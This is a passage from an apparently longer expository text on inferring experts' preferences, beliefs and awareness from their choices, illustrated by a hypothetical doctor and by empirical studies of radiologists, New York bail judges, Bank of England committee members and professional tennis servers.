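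Suppose the doctor favours the new drug because its maker pays her, and she knows that the health service is auditing her prescriptions. She values the new drug 2 units more than the old one, but each time she prescribes the old one she looks impartial, which is worth 4 units to her. The old drug is therefore worth 2 units more to her overall, and she prescribes it 88 per cent of the time. An honest doctor who dislikes the new drug prescribes the old one just as often.

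Suppose the observer starts with even odds and ignores the possibility that the doctor is misleading him. After she prescribes the old drug five times, he puts the probability that she favours the new drug at about 0.00005. If he instead thinks that one in ten doctors who favour the new drug would mislead him, that probability never falls below 0.09, however long she keeps prescribing the old drug. He can use her record to rule out that she openly favours the new drug, but not to tell whether she is misleading him or honestly favours the old one.

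High stakes helped to tell a rule from a dislike, but they don't help here, because both doctors would prescribe the new drug 88 per cent of the time to the patient with weak kidneys, who gains 4 units from it. The observer needs a change in the audience instead. If the misleading doctor believes that nobody will see a prescription, she has no reason to pretend, so she prescribes the new drug to 88 per cent of ordinary patients, while the honest doctor prescribes it to 12 per cent. Records from before the health service announced its audit could therefore expose her, unless she was already expecting it.

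### Checks an observer can run

The simplest check is to fit the model to part of the record and predict the rest. An observer who is certain that the doctor prescribes the old drug 88 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 70, would discover his error this way. Over the next hundred prescriptions, he should expect about 88 for the old drug, give or take 3, and he will see about 70. The check cannot detect errors that leave the predictions unchanged. These include mistaking unawareness for a rule, trusting a doctor who is consistently misleading the observer, and even adopting the reversed planner from the argument about unknown planners.

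Milli and Dragan point out that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring the mental states behind them. Their numerical example fits a survey of nine doctors, three of whom are unaware of the new drug and six of whom have a rule against it. When someone mentions the drug, two of the unaware doctors ask what it is and one says nothing. Four of the doctors with the rule object and two say nothing. Models A and B both have the correct probabilities for the unaware doctors, but the probability that a doctor with the rule objects is two in three under model A, which is correct, and one in three under model B. The doctors' reactions are therefore four times as probable under model A as under model B. But suppose the observer starts with even odds between unawareness and the rule, and a doctor says nothing. The odds stay even under model A and become 2 to 1 for the rule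 under model B, which is correct because two of the three silent doctors have the rule.

Model B does better here only because its error offsets the error in the prior. Two thirds of the doctors have the rule, so the prior should have been 2 to 1. With that prior, model A gives the right answer and model B is overconfident. An observer who improves one part of a model may therefore get worse answers until he corrects the others. He can detect this only by comparing the inferred mental states of some experts with their true ones, learned for example from interviews. Even then, he may miss errors that affect only the experts he didn't interview.

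Another check is to test the method on simulated experts. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) uses *recovery simulations*, in which researchers generate choices from a known model with known parameters and see whether their analysis recovers both. If the observer simulated doctors with the rule and doctors who were unaware, he would find that his method couldn't distinguish the two groups by their prescriptions, and that he needed other data. The simulation would also reveal programming mistakes. But an observer who had never thought of unawareness wouldn't simulate it, so the check wouldn't reveal this problem.

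The observer can also repeat the analysis with different assumptions. If the inferred value of health moves from 2 to 2.02 when the discount factor changes from 0.9 to 0.89, the estimate doesn't depend much on the exact factor. If the doctor's inferred preferences reverse, he shouldn't report them without better evidence about how she discounts the future. This check misses errors in anything he holds fixed. If he varies one assumption at a time, it can also miss two errors that matter only in combination.

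Predictions about a changed situation can expose errors that don't show up in ordinary records. After seeing the doctor prescribe the old drug fifty times, the observer who left out unawareness could give her the trial report and predict that she will go on as before. If she was unaware, and is as likely to favour the new drug as to dislike it once she has read about it, there is a 73 per cent chance that she will prescribe it to at least one of her next five patients, which is very unlikely under his model. There is a 27 per cent chance that she won't, in which case his prediction will hold even though his model is wrong.

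When a prediction fails, the observer can't tell from the failure alone which of his assumptions was wrong. If the doctor unexpectedly keeps prescribing the drug after it stops working, he may be wrong about her choice rule or her reward, or she may not know that the drug has stopped working. He can test whether she knew by telling her and watching what she prescribes next.

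## Studies of radiologists, judges and central bankers

An observer who suspects that the doctor has never heard of the new drug can tell her about it and watch what she prescribes next. Researchers who study thousands of professionals can rarely intervene this way, so they look for records that already contain the comparison they need, either by chance or because of how an institution runs.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

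Some radiologists diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays much more often than their colleagues. They may be more afraid of missing a case, or worse at reading X-rays. Earlier research on medical decisions tended to allow for only one of these explanations. In 2016, Jason Abaluck and others assumed that physicians were equally skilled and differed only in how readily they diagnosed. In 2017, Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod assumed that physicians wanted the same things and differed only in skill.

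Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, let both vary. They used 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US military. Which radiologist reads an X-ray depends largely on who is working when the patient arrives, so assignment is close to random and radiologists at the same hospital see similar mixes of patients. The researchers count a miss when a radiologist finds no pneumonia but the patient comes back within ten days and is diagnosed with it. They can't count false alarms, because once a patient has taken antibiotics, they often can't tell whether she had pneumonia.

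Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise her chance of being diagnosed with pneumonia from 8.9 to 12.3 per cent. Moving her from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates to one at the 90th would raise her chance of going home with undetected pneumonia from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent. Radiologists who diagnosed more cases also missed more, whereas they would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in their fear of missing a case.

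When patients are randomly assigned, this pattern is evidence about skill. Suppose radiologist A diagnoses 120 of every 1,000 patients and misses 15 cases, while radiologist B diagnoses 100 and misses 5. If 50 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia, A finds 35 cases and raises 85 false alarms, and B finds 45 cases and raises 55. A does worse on both counts, so if she read X-rays as well as B, no way of weighing misses against false alarms could justify her record. The observer doesn't need to know how many patients were ill, as long as the rate is the same for both radiologists, because A finds 10 fewer cases than B and diagnoses 20 more patients, so she must have raised 30 more false alarms.

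Many pairs of radiologists can't be ranked this way. If A had diagnosed 120 patients and missed only 3 cases, she would have found more pneumonia than B but also given more false alarms. She might be just as skilled as B and more worried about misses, or the two might also differ in skill.

To estimate skill and preferences, Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which each radiologist gets a more or less accurate impression of the patient's condition and diagnoses pneumonia when the impression is strong enough. They estimate that the average radiologist considers a miss 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, she should diagnose pneumonia whenever she thinks its probability is above 1/7.71, or 13 per cent.

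Radiologists who share this cutoff can still diagnose at very different rates. For example, two radiologists might each have 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia.

| | More skilled | Less skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose X-rays look suspicious | 60 | 160 |
| Share of these who have pneumonia | 75% | 25% |
| Patients whose X-rays look clear | 940 | 840 |
| Share of these who have pneumonia | 0.5% | 1.2% |
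| Diagnosed | 60 | 160 |
| Missed | 5 | 10 |

Both radiologists diagnose pneumonia in every patient whose X-ray looks suspicious to them. The less skilled one diagnoses more patients because she can't rule out pneumonia in as many of them, and she misses more cases because some X-rays that look clear to her show signs of it.

An observer who assumed that the two were equally skilled would get her preferences badly wrong. He would think that she could pick out the 60 suspicious patients as well as her colleague, and had chosen to diagnose another 100 who each had about a 0.5 per cent chance of being ill. That would make sense only if she thought a miss was 187 times as bad as a false alarm. He could have noticed the error from her misses, since someone that skilled and that anxious about missing cases should hardly miss anything.

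The estimates suggest that radiologists differ considerably in skill and less in their preferences. The correlation between a radiologist's impression and the patient's condition averages 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The weight they place on a missed diagnosis ranges from 5.60 to 7.91, which corresponds to probability cutoffs for diagnosis of 15 to 11 per cent. Differences in skill account for 39 per cent of the variation in diagnoses and 78 per cent of the variation in outcomes. A guideline that made everyone diagnose at the same rate could therefore do harm, because less skilled radiologists are unsure more often and so have good reason to diagnose more often. Training would do more good than such a guideline. More skilled radiologists spend longer on their reports but write shorter ones, which suggests that some of the difference in skill comes from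 effort.

The ranking of radiologists uses no prior and hardly any theory, but it requires patients to be assigned to radiologists nearly at random. In the full sample, Chan and colleagues found small differences between the patients of radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia often and the patients of those who diagnosed it rarely. Their main results held at hospitals where these differences were negligible. Some patients with missed pneumonia presumably went to other hospitals, but this wouldn't reverse any ranking if it happened equally often to every radiologist's patients.

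The figure of 6.71 is much less secure, because it depends on the fitted model and on what radiologists believe. Suppose 5 per cent of patients have pneumonia but a radiologist thinks that 10 per cent do. She will diagnose it more readily than she would if her belief were correct, and an observer who assumes it is correct will attribute the extra diagnoses to fear of missing cases. If he estimates her ratio at 6.71, the true one is about 3.2. The same problem arose with the surgeon, and data on misses don't solve it, because they show only how well a radiologist sorts patients.

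A single measure of skill may also hide differences between kinds of skill. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) models doctors who treat suspected urinary infections, and treats judging risk from a patient's history and reading test results as separate skills. A dipstick test is standard, but examining a sample under a microscope takes extra equipment and training. A doctor could be good at judging risk but poor at reading tests, or the reverse, and would need different help in each case.

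### Bail decisions that no preference can explain

Chan and colleagues mention a similar pattern among bail judges. Jon Kleinberg and others found in 2018 that when more lenient judges released extra defendants, crime rose by about as much as if they had picked those defendants at random. A judge who predicted risk well would have released the safest defendants first.

Judges in New York City decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) describe this as a decision based on predicting whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, and they expect it to be hard even for experienced judges. When a judge detains someone who seems low-risk, she may have predicted badly, but she may also take missed hearings very seriously or have noticed something in the courtroom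 that was not recorded in the file.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, derives a test for whether a decision maker, such as a judge, makes systematically wrong predictions. He looks for decisions that accurate predictions could not have produced, whatever private information the judge had and whatever her preferences were, within certain limits on those preferences.

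Suppose a judge releases defendants when she thinks their risk of missing court is below some cutoff, which depends on how bad she thinks a missed hearing is compared with jailing someone needlessly. If her predictions are accurate on average, then for every type of defendant with the same cutoff,

failure rate of those released ≤ cutoff ≤ failure rate of those detained, had they been released

This argument holds even if the judge has private information. That information helps her distinguish between defendants of the same type, but everyone she releases still falls below the cutoff and everyone she detains falls above it. So if the people she releases from one group fail to appear more often than the people she detains from another group would have, no cutoff fits her decisions and her predictions must be wrong.

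Detained defendants cannot miss a hearing, so nobody knows how many would have if released. If cases reach judges more or less at random, comparison with a more lenient judge can narrow the range. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 out of every 100 older defendants, and 12 of them miss court. A lenient judge with a similar mix of cases releases 96 out of 100, and 16 of them miss court. If all 100 were released, between 16 and 20 would miss court, depending on how many of the four the lenient judge detained would have failed to appear. The 40 people the strict judge detained must therefore include between 4 and 8 who would have missed court, or 10 to 20 per cent.

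Suppose that 25 per cent of the younger defendants she releases miss court. That is more than 20 per cent, so she is releasing younger defendants who are riskier on average than the older ones she keeps in jail. Without the lenient judge, the observer could not have detected this mistake, because all 40 of the detained defendants might have missed court if released.

The conclusion depends on her using the same cutoff for both groups. If she thinks jail does more harm to the young, she can reasonably accept more risk before detaining them, and her decisions are no longer contradictory. The observer therefore has to say in advance which characteristics may affect what the judge wants and which may affect only her predictions. If every characteristic could affect her preferences, he could never show that she had made a mistake, much as Armstrong and Mindermann would expect.

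Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to the passage quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The figure is a minimum because the test detects a judge's mistakes only when the limits are tight enough, so judges who pass may also predict badly. The test uses classical statistics rather than Bayesian inference, so it has no prior on a judge's preferences and gives no probability that she holds a particular one. A badly chosen prior therefore cannot explain the result.

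A judge's unstated aims seem to me the weakest point.

However, a judge may have aims that the test leaves out. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, which helps to justify the test's limits on their preferences, but a judge may privately worry about new crimes as well. She might then detain a man because she thinks he is dangerous, even though he would certainly turn up for his hearing. If the observer measures only missed hearings, the judge will seem to have overestimated his risk of flight when she was trying to prevent a crime.

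Other researchers use the same random assignment without trying to infer what judges think. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used it to estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants, including those whom judges had detained. They attributed two thirds of New York City's racial gap in release rates to the disparate impact of judges' decisions. Their measure includes disparate impact from any source, so the figure alone doesn't separate prejudice from poor prediction.

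### Central bankers who disagree about interest rates

The radiologists' and judges' errors sometimes became known later. Nobody ever learns for certain whether a central bank chose the right interest rate, so an observer of central bankers lacks that evidence.

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee meets regularly to set interest rates. Five of its nine members are *internals*, who help run the Bank, and four are *externals*, whom the government appoints from outside. The Bank publishes each member's vote. A member who votes for a higher rate than her colleagues may be more averse to inflation (a "hawk" rather than a "dove"), or she may think inflation is a bigger threat.

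Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014), in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, studied 142 meetings between 1997 and 2009, 64 per cent of which had at least one dissenting vote. They treat each meeting as a choice between a higher and a lower rate. The higher rate is right if the economy is in an inflationary state, and the lower rate is right if it isn't. A member votes for the higher rate when

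log(q / (1 − q)) + (2s − 1) / (2σ²) ≥ log((1 − θ) / θ)

Everyone assigns the inflationary state a probability q based on public information. Each member also has a private reading of the economy, s, which is centred on 1 in the inflationary state and on 0 otherwise. The typical error in this reading is σ, so a smaller σ means more expertise. The loss from wrongly choosing the lower rate is θ and the loss from wrongly choosing the higher one is 1 − θ, so a hawk has a high θ. The left side is the member's log odds of inflation after applying Bayes' rule, and the right side is the cutoff.

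A hawk votes for the higher rate more often in both states, while an expert votes for it more often when inflation threatens and less often when it doesn't. The researchers couldn't observe the state, but they could estimate its probability from public expectations and from how the members voted together. On their estimates, if public information made the two states equally likely and four of the five internal members voted for the higher rate, those five votes would make the inflationary state more than 100 times as likely as the other. Each member's vote can therefore be checked against colleagues' votes, as the radiologists' judgments were checked against returning patients.

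Hansen and colleagues measured public expectations using the prices of financial options and a Reuters survey that asked 30 to 50 economists how the committee would vote. The survey was a good guide to q, and the prices added little information. Both predict the committee's decision rather than the state of the economy, so the researchers estimated how the survey was related to q instead of assuming the two were equal.

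They then followed a two-step method that Matias Iaryczower and Matthew Shum had developed for US Supreme Court justices. They estimated how often each group votes for the higher rate in each state, then solved for the θ and σ that would produce those frequencies. The members in this model are Bayesians, but the researchers used maximum likelihood, which finds the best-fitting values without a prior on them. The data had too few votes to estimate each of the 27 members separately, so the researchers compared groups.

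| | Internals | Externals |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in private reading, σ | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Cost of wrongly choosing the lower rate, θ | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Votes for the higher rate if inflation threatens | 94% | 71% |
| Votes for the higher rate if it doesn't | 15% | 10% |

The percentages in the table follow from the estimates when q is 0.5. Internals seem to be more hawkish and better informed than externals. An internal votes for the higher rate once she thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that inflation is a threat, while an external waits until the chance is 66 per cent. In such uncertain months, an internal's private information would raise her chance of choosing correctly from 50 per cent to about 90 per cent.

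Members with the same preferences and expertise can still vote differently because their readings differ. When the researchers divided the committee by age, by career or by whether members had a doctorate, they found no significant differences in θ or σ. They conclude that for most such divisions, votes differ mainly because beliefs about the economy differ. Earlier studies of the committee had looked only at preferences.

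The estimates of θ in the table assume *sincere* voting, in which members vote as if their own vote decided the matter. A *strategic* member would reason that her vote matters only if the other eight are split evenly, and would consider what such a split implied about the economy. An external member's eight colleagues are five internals and three externals, while an internal member's are four of each. Internals vote for the higher rate more readily, so a tie among an external's colleagues is weaker evidence of inflation than a tie among an internal's. Part of the externals' reluctance to vote for higher rates might therefore come from this reasoning instead of dovishness. Under the strategic assumption, the estimates of θ are 0.54 for internals and 0.51 for externals, so the difference almost vanishes. The estimates of σ stay the same.

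Hansen and colleagues prefer the sincere version because it predicted votes slightly better in meetings they had left out of the estimation, with an average error 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points smaller. That is weak evidence for deciding whether preferences differ greatly or hardly at all.

Even if we knew that members voted sincerely, the method would record any difference in their starting probabilities as a difference in preference. It assumes that members share the probability q, which enters the rule in the same way as the preference θ. An external with a θ of 0.34 who starts from even odds votes exactly like a neutral one who starts from a 34 per cent chance of inflation. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reading θ broadly enough to include other sources of bias, such as reliance on an economic model that usually recommends higher rates. The study is therefore stronger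 evidence that members see the economy differently than that they want different things.

The source of the internals' hawkishness is also unclear. The researchers regrouped members by whether they had worked in central banking before, and found a slightly larger difference in preferences. They infer that experience of central banking matters more than the current job. But only one external, Charles Goodhart, had that experience, so the comparison depends heavily on his votes.

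Members may also vote to impress others. Hansen and McMahon's *What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?* (2010) found that external members have information that internal members lack, but may exaggerate their expertise to win reappointment, in which case a vote against the consensus would partly be a way to display expertise. Their *First Impressions Matter* (2015) tested a model in which members signal how tough they are on inflation. The model predicted that all members would become less tough over time, and that those who cared more about output would change the most. The committee's votes supported both predictions. An observer who took a new member's early votes as sincere would therefore probably think her more hawkish than she is.

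### Tennis servers and a known goal

Sometimes the observer can assume he knows what the expert wants. Rawat and Rust give the example of chess, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A professional tennis player also wants to win, so her choices when serving may reveal what she believes about how to win.

In "Disequilibrium Play in Tennis" (2025), Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, John Rust and Kin-Ping Wong used shot-by-shot records from the Match Charting Project to study how leading professionals choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. A server has to vary the direction to stay unpredictable, but if she is choosing well against the receiver's current behaviour, every direction she uses should give her the same chance of winning the game. If one gave her a better chance, she should use it more. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that these chances were equal.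 They also used dynamic programming to calculate the best serving strategy from every score, and found that most of the elite servers could have won significantly more often by using it.

Suppose a server wins 68 per cent of points when she aims left and 62 per cent when she aims right, but aims each way half the time. If she wants only to win the point and always takes the option she thinks best, she must mistakenly believe that both directions work equally well. We could not draw a similar conclusion about the surgeon because we did not know how she weighed success against failure.

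An observer who knows the server's goal still needs a choice rule. With a softmax β of 1 and a point worth 1 unit, a server who knew the true percentages would aim left only 51.5 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from half. Her even split could therefore come from a mistaken belief or from imprecise choice. She may also be planning further ahead than the observer assumes. If she aimed left more often now, the receiver might start to expect it, so it may be worth using her weaker serve occasionally to keep the stronger one effective for an important moment. The study uses classical statistics and calculations of the best strategy to test whether servers play as well as they could. To infer a server's beliefs from the results, an observer needs further assumptions about how she chooses.

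### What the records added

In each of these studies, the researchers needed something besides the experts' own choices.

| Experts | What they had besides choices | What they had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Nearly random patients and later evidence of misses | Correct beliefs about how common pneumonia is |
| Bail judges | Nearly random cases, missed hearings and more lenient colleagues | Limits on which characteristics affect preferences |
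| Central bankers | Colleagues' votes and a survey of expectations | A shared starting probability and sincere voting |
| Tennis servers | The rules of the game and the result of each point | That players want only to win |

Random assignment and later outcomes are the most convincing of these additions, because the observer can partly check them. He can compare the patients assigned to different radiologists, but he can't check whether a central banker voted sincerely. A ranking of two radiologists, or a finding that a judge's predictions are inconsistent, is also easier to believe than an estimate of how many false alarms a miss is worth, because the estimate requires stronger assumptions.

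None of these studies starts with a prior on one expert's preferences and beliefs and updates it to a posterior. The radiologist study comes closest, because it estimates how skill and preferences vary across the profession. An observer could use that distribution as a prior for a radiologist he had just started to watch.

All four studies also avoid the question of awareness. A radiologist knows she can diagnose pneumonia, a judge knows she can release the defendant, the committee's members know which rates are under discussion, and every server knows she can aim left or right. The doctor's case is harder because she may not know that the new drug exists. Random assignment would show that she prescribes it less than colleagues with similar patients, and her patients' later health would show whether this harmed them. But if she never prescribes it, her patients' treatment and results are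 the same whether she has a rule against the drug or has never heard of it.
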